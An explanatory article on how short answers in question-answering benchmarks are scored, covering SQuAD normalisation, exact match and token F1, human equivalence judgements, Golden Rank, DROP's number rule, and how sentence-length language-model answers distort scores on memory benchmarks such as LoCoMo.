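# Scoring short answers in question answering: exact match, token F1, edit distance and their alternatives

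## How a short answer is scored: normalisation, exact match and token F1

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. Researchers measure progress by giving a system a fixed list of questions and counting how many it gets right. When the answers are short, such as a name, a date or a phrase, a few lines of code usually do the counting. For each question, the code compares the system's answer, called the candidate answer, with at least one reference answer that a person wrote or approved. Both terms follow Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, a Google Research paper on how well this comparison works.

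The comparison can go wrong in two ways. If a system is asked whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806 and answers "Napoleon" when the reference is "Napoleon's", a strict program withholds the point because the strings differ, though hardly any human marker would object. This error is a false denial. A loose program risks false credit, which means giving points for a wrong answer. Loosening the comparison usually reduces false denials but increases false credit.

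An extractive question answering system must copy a span, a continuous stretch of text, from a passage that comes with the question. A generative system writes the answer in its own words, which makes scoring harder because a right answer can take almost any form. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) listed easier evaluation as one benefit of restricting answers to spans. Their Stanford Question Answering Dataset has 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and paid online workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The dataset came with two metrics, exact match and token F1. Other benchmarks then adopted them, including benchmarks for generative systems, although the metrics are poorly suited to those systems' sentence-length answers.

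### Cleaning the strings

Both metrics start with normalisation, which means cleaning the two strings so that trivial differences disappear before the comparison. The *Official evaluation script for SQuAD version 2.0* passes candidate and reference through the same function, which does four things in a fixed order:

1. It turns every letter into lower case.
2. It deletes every punctuation mark on Python's standard list and leaves no space behind.
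3. It replaces "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as whole words.
4. It collapses runs of white space into single spaces and trims the ends.

So "The Eiffel Tower." and "Eiffel tower" both become "eiffel tower". The script for the earlier version of the dataset, preserved in TensorFlow's *Evaluation of SQuAD predictions (version 1.1)*, uses the same four steps.

The order of these steps can change the result. Removing punctuation before articles turns "U.S.A." into "usa", which the article rule leaves unchanged. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, the article rule would delete the "a" because it stands alone between two full stops, and the answer would become "us".

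### The two formulas

Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised candidate equals the normalised reference, character for character, and 0 otherwise.

Token F1 gives partial credit. The script splits both normalised strings at the spaces into words, or tokens, and counts the words they share. Call that count m, the number of words in the candidate c, and the number in the reference r. Then:

precision = m / c

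recall = m / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (c + r)

Precision is the share of candidate words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that occur in the candidate. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. This stops a system from scoring well by returning the whole passage. For example, a 100-word candidate that contains both words of a two-word reference has perfect recall, but its F1 is only 4/102, or 0.04.

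If the reference is "in the house" and the candidate is "house", then on the raw words m is 1, precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. Normalisation deletes "the", which leaves "in house" as the reference. Recall rises to 1/2 and F1 to 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. Exact match is 0 either way. A single word changes F1 a lot when answers are this short, so two F1 scores are comparable only if the same normaliser was used for both.

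Token F1 treats the overlap as a multiset, so a repeated word counts as many times as it occurs in both strings. "New York, New York" against "New York" has four words against two, with two in common, and scores 0.67. Token F1 ignores word order, so "Man bites dog" against "dog bites man" scores 1.0, while exact match gives it 0. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, by Breck, Burger and colleagues, used this pair to warn against scoring by word overlap. Ignoring word order matters little for extractive systems, which copy a continuous stretch of text and so have few chances to reorder its words, but a generative system can put words in any order.

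### Several references, many questions

People who highlight an answer in the same paragraph often choose slightly different stretches of it. Rajpurkar's team therefore collected at least two additional answers for each question in the parts of the dataset kept for evaluation. The script scores the candidate against every reference and keeps the highest score, separately for exact match and F1.

Suppose the only reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the candidate is "monsoon trough". After normalisation the reference has four words, two of them shared, and F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67, with an exact match of 0. Add "monsoon trough" as another reference and both scores become 1. The phrases are a real case of human disagreement in the dataset. To see how well people do by this yardstick, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second human answer to each test question as if a system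 had given it and kept the rest as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and the mismatches came mostly from inessential words that one person included and another left out. (Systems had passed the human exact-match figure by 2018.)

Because the rule takes the maximum over references, adding a reference can raise a score but never lower it. Bulian and colleagues scored three systems on SQuAD, first with one reference per question and then with all of them, three on average. F1 rose by 7.5 to 7.7 points for each system. Scores on datasets with different numbers of references per question are therefore not directly comparable.

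The last step is a plain average over questions, usually on a scale of 0 to 100:

score = (100 / N) × sum over the N questions of the best score against any reference

Every question has the same weight, regardless of answer length. A candidate that exactly matches a reference also has an F1 of 1, so average F1 cannot be lower than average exact match, except in some cases involving empty strings.

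### Questions without an answer

The second version of the dataset added 53,775 questions that look answerable from the paragraph but are not. The right response is to abstain by returning an empty string. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives abstaining on these questions a score of 1 and any other response a score of 0, on both metrics.

Unanswerable questions get no partial credit, so the overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 combines a graded score with an all-or-nothing one. In the test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. The best system in the 2018 paper reached 66.3. The script also prints separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions, which are more informative than the overall F1.

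### What normalisation breaks

The cleaning steps are meant to keep correct answers from being marked wrong, and they do this for differences in capitalisation and stray articles. But each step also deletes information, and sometimes the answer depends on what was deleted.

Deleting punctuation does the most damage to numbers. It removes the decimal point, so "1.5 million" becomes "15 million". A system that answers "15 million" when the reference is "1.5 million" therefore scores 1 on both exact match and F1, despite a tenfold error. The price "$10.30" and the time "10:30" both become "1030". Normalisation also removes minus signs and the symbols that distinguish "$5" from "5%".

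Deleting articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so exact match treats them as the same answer. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, inherited the SQuAD rules, including the deletion of English articles, and 67 of its 911 reference answers contain a free-standing "a". At most those 67 answers can be scored wrongly this way, since the score is wrong only when a system leaves the letter out. The paper describes F1 as essentially unaffected. This is fair for longer answers, where one lost word changes the score little, but "vitamin" still wrongly gets an F1 of 1.0 against "vitamin A". *IndoNutriQA* plans to drop the article step in future releases.

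Normalisation removes articles, so an answer such as the blood group "A" becomes an empty string. The SQuAD 2.0 script discards references that normalise to nothing, and if none remain it treats the question as unanswerable. The candidate "A" then scores 1 because it also normalises to nothing, but an empty answer scores 1 too. The SQuAD 1.1 script counts "A" against "A" as an exact match but gives it an F1 of 0, because there are no words left to share.

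Removing apostrophes causes the opposite error. "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons", which doesn't match "napoleon", so the Warsaw answer scores 0 on exact match and, because no tokens overlap, 0 on F1. Removing hyphens causes the same problem, because "long-term" becomes "longterm", which shares no token with "long term".

Other benchmarks use different rules. The script for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, replaces punctuation with a space where SQuAD deletes it, and also covers the curly quotation marks missing from Python's punctuation list (TensorFlow, *Official evaluation script for v1.0 of the TriviaQA dataset*). The rules for VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, keep decimal points, apostrophes and colons. VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains that removing the apostrophe would turn "girl's" into the plural "girls", and that colons often belong to times of day.

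| Original string | SQuAD | TriviaQA | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 15 million | 1 5 million | 1.5 million |
| 100,978 | 100978 | 100 978 | 100978 |
| 2:50 pm | 250 pm | 2 50 pm | 2:50 pm |
| Napoleon's | napoleons | napoleon s | napoleon's |
| long-term | longterm | long term | long term |
| vitamin A | vitamin | vitamin | vitamin |

The TriviaQA rule at least partly fixes the decimal error. "1 5 million" no longer matches "15 million" exactly, though its F1 is still 0.4. The rule also raises the F1 of "Napoleon" against "Napoleon's" from 0 to 0.67, but "100,978" no longer shares any tokens with "100978". VQA's rules handle numbers best but still give "Napoleon" no credit against "Napoleon's". All three sets of rules get the vitamin example wrong.

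More elaborate normalisation can fail in more ways. DROP, a benchmark in which systems count, sort and calculate from a paragraph, has a normaliser that rewrites every number in a standard form, so that a reference of "10" becomes "10.0". When Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B were current, Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post traces part of the problem to the order of the steps. When a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the code read the number and the next word as one piece, failed to recognise a number in it, and left it unchanged. A later step split the piece apart, but the candidate's "10" no longer matched the reference's "10.0", so a correct answer scored zero. Because of this and a separate fault in how the test cut off the models' output, Hugging Face removed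 DROP from the ranking.

### Where the metrics came from

The problem predates the datasets, going back at least to 1999, when the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST, opened a question answering track. Systems returned short snippets of text, and human judges marked them. Those judgements were hard to reuse because a new system seldom returned exactly the string that a judge had already seen. In 2000, Voorhees and Tice proposed writing a string pattern for each question and accepting any answer that fits it. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* page calls this a "partial solution". For example, a pattern cannot detect when a system has drawn a right answer from a document that does not support it.

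Scoring by shared words began at about the same time at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Deep Read* (1999), Hirschman, Light and colleagues computed word precision and recall for a system that answered questions about children's stories. The publisher's answer "Library of Congress" has two content words after "of" is dropped. A match with seven content words, including both of these, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 29%. Later that year an overlapping team, Breck, Burger and colleagues, introduced the F measure in *A Sys Called Qanda*. Bulian and colleagues credit them with what is, to their knowledge, the first use of token F1 for automatic evaluation. But Breck's team used F to pick the best-fitting alternative in the answer key, an early form of the best-over-references rule, and then compared only recall with the verdicts of human judges, finding a correlation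 of 0.84.

In 2000 the same group built Qaviar, a marking program that accepted an answer if its word recall passed a threshold. Qaviar agreed with the TREC judges on 93% to 95% of 37,927 responses, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time, because the judges had rejected 32,159 of those responses. The answer key also drew on the responses that the judges were marking.

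Breck and colleagues argued that recall alone was enough only while all responses had roughly the same length, and that precision would be needed once lengths varied. Token F1, which SQuAD used sixteen years later, includes both. Breck and colleagues also doubted that doubling the recall, say from 1/3 to 2/3, makes an answer twice as good, which was one of their reasons for reducing every score to right or wrong. SQuAD instead averages the fractional F1 scores.

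## Where exact match and token F1 misjudge extracted answers

One way to test a metric is to score human answers with it. On SQuAD 1.1, people score 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on token F1, according to the SQuAD 2.0 paper by Rajpurkar and colleagues. On the first version of FQuAD, a French dataset built in the same way, people score 78.4 and 92.1. It matters why they lose points, because both metrics are still standard for extractive benchmarks. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, uses them on QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation.

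### How people score

The human score for SQuAD 1.1 is based on one person's answer to each question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues later said this method probably underestimates human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0 they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of answering and of shorter answers. This gave human scores of 86.9 on exact match and 89.5 on F1. The scores are close partly because F1 gives no partial credit on unanswerable questions.

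FQuAD has three answers per question. In *FQuAD*, d'Hoffschmidt, Belblidia and colleagues (2020) scored each answer in turn against the other two as references, then averaged the three runs.

An exact match has an F1 of 1, so the gap between the average F1 and the exact match score comes entirely from partial credit on the remaining answers. Human answers on SQuAD 1.1 scored 82.3 on exact match and 91.2 on F1. The 17.7% that matched no reference contributed the 8.9-point difference, so their average F1 was 8.9 / 17.7, or 0.50. The same calculation for FQuAD 1.0 gives 13.7 / 21.6, or 0.63. Most of the mismatches on SQuAD came from inessential words rather than wrong answers.

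Longer answers leave more room for such differences. After normalisation, the average answer has 2.72 words in SQuAD 1.1 and 4.24 in the second version of FQuAD. d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues found that human exact match drops quickly as answers get longer, in both English and French, while human F1 drops much less. On "who" questions in French, people score 90.5 on exact match and 95.7 on F1. On "why" questions, which need longer answers, they score 56.8 and 88.1.

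d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues also attribute part of the gap between the languages to the number of references, three per question in French against 4.8 in English. But 4.8 is the number collected for SQuAD 2.0. Bulian and colleagues count about three per question in the SQuAD 1.1 development set, so answer length is the better-supported explanation.

Models can exceed all of these human scores. On the test set of FQuAD 1.1, the larger version of CamemBERT, a French language model, scored 82.1 on exact match and 92.2 on F1, while people scored 75.9 and 91.2. The smaller version beat people on exact match (78.4) but not on F1 (88.4). A model trained on 50,000 highlighted answers can learn how much text annotators tend to highlight, which a person with 30 seconds per question has little chance to do. A model's lead over people on exact match may therefore come more from learning that habit than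 from reading better.

### Asking people whether two answers are equivalent

Bulian and colleagues measured the problem directly by asking people to compare candidates with references. Their definition of answer equivalence is deliberately one-sided. Given a question and its passage, a candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

- It contains at least the relevant information in the reference.
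- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

A candidate that improves on the reference therefore gets full credit, while one that leaves out something relevant gets none.

Raters saw the question, the passage, the reference and the candidate, and answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the second answer completely different from the first?
2. Would the second answer tell the asker at least as much as the first, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
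3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does the second answer add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

A "yes" to question 1 or 2 ended the rating. The candidate counted as equivalent only if the rater answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. An earlier version asked whether the second answer could replace the first, which confused raters.

The team split the SQuAD training set into five parts, trained five copies of the Albert model on four parts each, and collected each copy's answers to the part it had not seen as candidates. For the development set, they collected answers from BiDAF, an early neural reader from 2016, and from XLNet and Luke, two later systems built on pre-trained language models. They dropped every candidate that exactly matched a reference and had people rate the rest, which produced 23,260 ratings of 17,655 pairs.

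Raters were unanimous on over 88% of the pairs with several ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.84, above the customary minimum of 0.8. *PEDANTS* (2024), a later and larger collection covering three other short-answer datasets, reports an alpha of 0.75 on the 6,626 examples that two people rated. Raters disagreed on 12.1% of these. Since people disagree on some pairs, no automatic metric should be expected to agree with a single rater every time.

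Overall, raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent, though exact match had scored every pair zero. They accepted 40% of BiDAF's non-matching answers, 66% of XLNet's and 67% of Luke's. As systems improve, a growing share of their apparent errors are correct answers in different words.

The table gives the scores on the SQuAD 1.1 development set. The last column is the percentage of answers that people consider correct.

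| System | Exact match | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.62 | 73.31 | 80.79 | 83.25 |
| XLNet | 88.60 | 86.63 | 94.15 | 96.67 |
| Luke | 89.76 | 87.30 | 94.99 | 96.76 |

Exact match is 7 to 12 points too low. F1 with all references is only about 2 points too low, but exact matches make up most of that average, and F1 underrates the remaining answers by more. Subtracting the exact matches, as for the human scores, gives XLNet's non-matching answers an average F1 of 0.49, although raters accepted 66% of them. BiDAF's non-matching answers have an average F1 of 0.32, and raters accepted 40% of them.

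The metrics also exaggerate the difference between the two best systems. Luke leads XLNet by 1.2 points on exact match and by 0.8 on F1. Human judges put the lead at 0.09, which is inside the margin of error of about 0.17 on each score.

The number of references matters more than the choice between these two systems. With a single reference, F1 falls about 10 points short of human judgement for all three systems. Adding the other references raises F1 by 7.5 points, which closes most of that gap. BEM, the matcher that Bulian's team trained on these ratings, gains only about 4 points from the extra references. A similar drop occurs in French. The larger CamemBERT, trained on FQuAD 1.0, scores 91.5 on F1 and 82.0 on exact match on FQuAD's test set, but 74.4 and 54.4 on PIAF, a French dataset with one reference per question. The datasets differ in other ways too, and d'Hoffschmidt and colleagues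 give the single reference as only one of the reasons for the drop.

### What the errors look like

Bulian et al. illustrate the failures with pairs from SQuAD. The F1 values below follow the SQuAD script. The paper reports 0.84 for the pair about NP, where the script gives 10/12, or 0.83, and 0.14 for the Warsaw pair, which is the F1 if articles are kept.

| Reference | Candidate | F1 | Acceptable? |
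|---|---|---|---|
| no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | yes |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | no |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
| women | Queen Bees | 0 | yes |
| location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.17 | yes |

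The simplest failure is marking a correct answer wrong because its wording differs from the reference. If a system is asked whether Tesla graduated from the university and answers "He never graduated from the university", it scores zero because the reference is "no". *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reworded 12 correct DROP answers without changing their meaning and ran the official scorer on them. Average F1 fell from 100 to 77.2. Six spelling changes lowered F1 by 45.7 points on average, while dates written in another form kept their full F1 even when they lost exact match. The overall loss is uncertain with so few examples, and the paper's interval runs from 5 to 42 points.

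Differences in units also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. The two ranges for the rise in sea level are equal, but they share no tokens, so both metrics give 0. Adding reference answers would help only if annotators thought of every unit. Approximate quantities, mismatches between percentages and absolute values, and numbers written as words cause similar errors.

Token F1 gives too much credit to answers that drop a qualifier, because it weights every word equally, whether or not the meaning depends on it. One question asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", but "rain", which is close to the opposite, still scores 0.67. Raters accepted neither "June" for "every June", which scores 0.67, nor "O notation" for "Big O notation", which scores 0.8.

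Token F1 is least reliable when right and wrong answers share most of their words by design. In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) studied ROPES, a dataset of questions about cause and effect that usually offer two options, such as "tip A or tip B". Two of the researchers rated 500 model answers that did not exactly match the reference, on a scale from 1 to 5. About 400 got a 1, including "tip A" given in place of "tip B", which had an F1 of 0.66.

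Normalisation makes the scoring error in this example worse. Without it, the two answers would share one of their two words, for an F1 of 0.5. The article rule deletes the "A" and leaves "tip" against "tip b", which scores 2/3. On questions of this form, a system that picks an option at random would average about 0.83. Across the 500 answers, the rank correlation between F1 and the human ratings was 0.59. Chen and colleagues still call F1 a reasonable metric for many span datasets, but conclude that its suitability depends on the kinds of questions and answers.

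The error in the NP pair is one of word order. NP, co-NP and P are classes of computational problems. That NP differs from co-NP and that P differs from NP are separate conjectures. Both strings contain "np", "is", "not", "equal" and "to". "NP" comes first in one statement and last in the other, but F1 still counts it as shared. Even a system that only copies spans can make this mistake when the passage states two similar claims, as this one does.

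Whether an answer is acceptable can also depend on the question. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" only because the question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most. If it had asked who is retiring, the shorter answer would be wrong. F1 would be 0.8 either way, because it compares only the two strings. Occasionally, acceptability depends on the passage. "Queen Bees" can stand for "women" in an answer to a question about Tesla because he used it as a metaphor for them. In a random sample of 100 pairs, Bulian's team found that only 2% to 3% needed a closer look at the passage.

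The last pair in the table is asymmetric. The question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference answer is only "location", while the candidate adds what is special about the location. Under the equivalence definition, replacing the reference with the candidate is an improvement, but the reverse would lose relevant information. F1 is symmetric, so it gives 0.17 in both directions. It also gives "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" only 0.29 against the reference "HIV/AIDS", although raters preferred the fuller answer.

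Correct answers are commonly marked wrong because they contain extra correct information. In *CFMatch* (2024), two annotators checked 250 answers from systems that do not have to copy from a passage, and 52.4% of them were correct but contained more than the reference. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the same explanation for why exact match gives lower scores than a language-model judge.

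### Does F1 measure degrees of correctness?

Bulian and colleagues say that F1's scale from 0 to 1 gives the false impression that an answer scoring 0.6 is twice as correct as one scoring 0.3, but they describe their evidence in three ways that do not quite agree. In the introduction, they say the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar wherever F1 is above 0. Later, they say that every band above 0 contains a sizeable portion of equivalent answers. In another passage, they say that almost all answers above 0 were equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement and with the counterexamples in the table above.

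Using F1 as a yes-or-no test requires a cut-off score above which an answer counts as correct. On the test split of the human ratings, a cut-off of 0.5 agrees with the raters on 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a rule that rejects every answer. The best cut-off, chosen on the training split, is only 0.2, and it agrees on about 83%. So most answers with moderate overlap are acceptable, and the important difference is between answers with little or no overlap and those with more.

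Exact match and token F1 also correlate only weakly with human judgments of newer models' answers. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight open-weight language models from 2023 and 2024 answer questions from four datasets and collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, F1 had a correlation of 0.40 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.22 for exact match. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raised the F1 correlation to 0.45, and raising it to 0.8 reduced the correlation to 0.24. The models wrote their answers freely, so wording varied more than it does in copied spans. Only one annotator judged each answer.

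F1 is somewhat informative. Its rank correlation with the ratings on Bulian's test pairs is 0.69, and the great majority of answers that raters judged completely different from the reference shared no word with it. But a score between 0 and 1 depends mostly on how many words are extra or missing, which is a poor guide to how wrong the answer is. Averaging hides this. A system that gets two questions out of three exactly right and scores 0 on the third averages 67. So does a system that answers every question with one word of a two-word reference, and its answers could be nearly all acceptable or nearly all wrong.

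### Golden Rank: how close the model came

Kamfonas and Alon (2022), in *What Can Secondary Predictions Tell Us?*, propose judging a near miss by how close the model came to choosing a correct answer, rather than by comparing words.

An extractive model assigns a probability to every possible span in the passage, including the empty span that stands for "no answer". The Golden Rank of a question is the position, counting from 0, of the most probable span that exactly matches any reference, when all spans are sorted from most to least probable. A rank of 0 means that the model's answer was an exact match, and a rank of 1 means that its second choice was the first to match.

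One of their examples comes from SQuAD 2.0, where the references include "twice as much" and "twice". The model's list began as follows:

| Rank | Span | Probability | Matches a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no answer) | 0.990 | no |
| 1 | twice as much | 0.0051 | yes |
| 2 | twice | 0.0044 | yes |
| 3 | twice as much (14.6 mg·L-1) | 0.0002 | no |
| 4 | about twice as much | 0.00003 | yes |

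The model abstained on an answerable question, so exact match and F1 are both 0, the same as for a wildly wrong answer. The Golden Rank is 1, which Kamfonas and Alon interpret to mean that the model came very close. That interpretation calls for more caution, because the model considered "no answer" nearly 200 times as likely as the correct span, and a rank doesn't measure how far apart the choices are.

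The list can also fill up with fragments. In another example, the model correctly answers "vertebrates", and its next three choices are "rtebrates", "brates" and "ve". Fragments like these could push a correct answer several places down the list without any real change in the model's reading comprehension.

Computing the rank requires the model's probabilities for its spans, which an ordinary scoring script doesn't receive. Answers written by people or by systems that generate free text don't come with a ranked list of spans. Kamfonas and Alon kept only the ten most probable spans for each question and assigned a rank of 10 to anything lower. Like exact match, the method gives no credit for a correct span that no annotator listed.

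To summarise a whole dataset, they take the ranks of all questions that the model got wrong and compute the interpolated median, which adjusts the ordinary median for how many values lie on either side of it:

GRIM = m + (a − b) / (2n)

In the formula for Golden Rank Interpolated Median (GRIM), m is the median rank, a and b are the numbers of questions ranked above and below m, and n is the number ranked exactly m. Over 16 experiments with the models of the time, F1 and exact match were almost linearly related, while GRIM was nearly independent of both.

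Independence does not make GRIM a better measure of quality, because GRIM can get worse as a model improves. A low value is supposed to be good, since it means that correct answers ranked just behind the top choice. But when a model starts getting these easy near misses right, only the harder questions remain, and its GRIM goes up. This tended to happen during training. When Kamfonas and Alon combined the best three models by majority vote, choosing them by GRIM gave an F1 of 85.5, against 87.3 when they chose by F1.

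Of 11,873 questions, 476 were answered incorrectly in all 16 experiments, and for 44 no run had a correct span among its top ten choices. Such questions are either very hard or have a wrong reference answer, so they are worth checking by hand.

### DROP's rule for numbers

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) modifies token F1 because 66.1% of the benchmark's training answers are numbers. It sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers in the candidate and the reference do not match, whatever other words they share.

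If the reference is "43 yards" and the candidate is "39 yards", ordinary token F1 is 0.5 because both contain "yards". Under DROP's rule the score is 0, so a system gets no credit for the right unit with the wrong quantity.

The number-matching rule matters only when the reference combines a number with words. If the reference is just "43", a candidate with any other number shares nothing with it and scores 0 even without the rule. The rule also lets some wrong numbers through. An example is *tatqa_metric.py*, a scoring script adapted from DROP's for TAT-QA, a benchmark with answers in tables and text. Its number check passes any candidate that shares at least one number with the reference. In an example from DROP's paper, the correct date is 3 March 1992 and the baseline system answered 2 March 1992. Both contain 1992, so the wrong date passes the check and scores 0.67.

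DROP's number-matching rule can also deny credit to a correct answer. Ordinary F1 gives the prediction "twelve yards" a score of 0.5 against the reference "12 yards". DROP's code recognises only digits as numbers, so it finds no match and reduces the score to 0.

TAT-QA's script leaves the number check off. For answers that come from arithmetic or counting, it sets F1 equal to exact match, so those answers get no partial credit.

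DROP avoids some trouble with units by letting annotators give a number as the answer only if the question named the unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?" Dua and colleagues found that people agree more on numbers than on spans, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81 for numbers and 0.62 for spans. Expert humans scored 96.4 F1 on DROP, about 5 points above the human score on SQuAD 1.1, even though DROP's questions are harder for machines.

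## How sentence-length answers from language models distort the scores

Systems that copy spans give answers about as long as the references. Language models often reply in whole sentences, and exact match and token F1 both penalise them for it. If the reference is "Sweden", the answer "The country is Sweden" gives the same information but scores 0 on exact match and at most 0.5 on token F1.

### What each extra word costs

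Suppose a candidate contains all r words of the reference plus e extra words. Recall is then 1 and precision is r / (r + e), so the F1 formula becomes:

F1 = 2r / (2r + e)

Exact match falls to 0 at the first extra word. F1 falls more gradually, but short references leave little room:

| Extra words | F1, one-word reference | F1, four-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
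| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The Sweden example comes from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an F1 of 0.40 for the sentence, counting all four words. The SQuAD normaliser deletes "the", which leaves two extra words and raises the F1 to 0.50.

A long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), which compares systems that store past conversations for a language model, gives an example in which the question is when Caroline went to a support group and the reference answer is "7 May 2023".

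| Candidate | Correct? | F1 as printed | F1 with SQuAD's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline went to the LGBTQ support group on May 7, 2023. | yes | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| May 7, 2023 | yes | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 8 May 2023 | no | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The printed figures count commas and full stops as words. Normalisation removes them, but the wrong date still beats the correct sentence.

### The first measurements on language models

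Researchers noticed the effect as soon as they tested language models on older benchmarks. In open-domain question answering, the system gets no passage and must search a large collection such as Wikipedia or rely on what it learned in training. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged the answers of 12 systems to 301 such questions by hand. Two annotators could use a search engine and did not know which system had written each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

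InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, came last of the 12 on exact match, with 12.6%, but the annotators judged 71.4% of its answers correct, which put it in joint fourth place. When the prompt also included 64 sample questions with short answers, exact match rose by 21.3 points to 33.9%, while human-judged accuracy rose by only 4.4 points to 75.8%, the highest of all. For DPR, an older system that copied its answers from passages, exact match was only 12.9 points below human-judged accuracy.

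Answer length explains only part of the shortfall. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match rejected, 10.1% contained the reference word for word inside an explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". The rest failed to match for other reasons, such as giving "July 4, 1960" where the reference was "1960". But most of the 12 systems gave short answers, so the proportion for language models alone was probably higher.

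The metrics also ordered the systems badly. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports a similar mismatch among five systems on Natural Questions, where the system that ranked last on word matching ranked third with human judges. On TriviaQA, however, the two rankings in the same paper are identical.

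### One model, three prompts

The models in those studies are long out of date, but answer length still distorts scores in 2026. Much of the recent evidence comes from LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, each spread over 19 to 32 sessions. Developers use it to test memory systems, which save parts of a conversation and retrieve them to answer questions. The usual baseline is "full context", in which the model reads the whole conversation in its prompt.

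Chen, Gu and colleagues ran this baseline with one model, GPT-4o-mini, and changed only the instructions for answering:

| Answering prompt | Token F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the SimpleMem paper | 18.7 |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt asking for terse answers | 52.9 |

F1 varied by 34 points across three runs with the same model and conversations. Chen, Gu and colleagues attribute the whole difference to wordiness. That is plausible, but they don't report answer lengths or judge scores for these runs, so some of the gain could come from better answers.

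The lowest figure may also be unreliable, because *SimpleMem* (2026), which introduced a memory system of that name, lists the same 18.70 for full context with a different model, GPT-4.1-mini. The match may be a coincidence, or the number may have carried over from one paper to the other. Without that figure, the scores for the other two prompts still differ by 16.8 points.

### Comparisons between published systems

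This swing is larger than most improvements that papers on memory systems report. *SimpleMem* reports an average F1 of 43.24 for its own system with GPT-4.1-mini, more than twice the full-context score. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) lists full context with the same model at 53.3, a figure taken from an earlier paper.

Part of that gap arises because SimpleMem's average gives LoCoMo's four question categories equal weight, while the Mem++ average gives every question equal weight. The table shows the Mem++ figures recomputed from its category scores using SimpleMem's method.

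| System, with GPT-4.1-mini | F1 in *SimpleMem* | F1 in *Mem++*, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 18.7 | 45.4 |
| A-Mem | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Mem0 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| SimpleMem | 43.2 | not listed |

The memory systems A-Mem and Mem0 score about the same in both papers, but the scores for full context, where the model just reads the conversation, differ by almost 27 points. SimpleMem would be slightly behind the higher full-context score. The answering prompt is the most likely cause of the difference between the papers, although the two sets of runs may differ in other ways. When Chen, Gu and colleagues tested SimpleMem and full context with one model and a strict language-model judge, full context scored 61.5 and SimpleMem 56.5.

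When a paper copies baseline scores from earlier papers, these differences remain in the comparison. *MemFit* (2026) reports 44.19 for its own system with Qwen3-8B and 33.45 for SimpleMem, the same score that *SimpleMem* reported nine months earlier. If *MemFit* copied that score, its lead of almost 11 points may partly reflect differences between the two papers' answering prompts.

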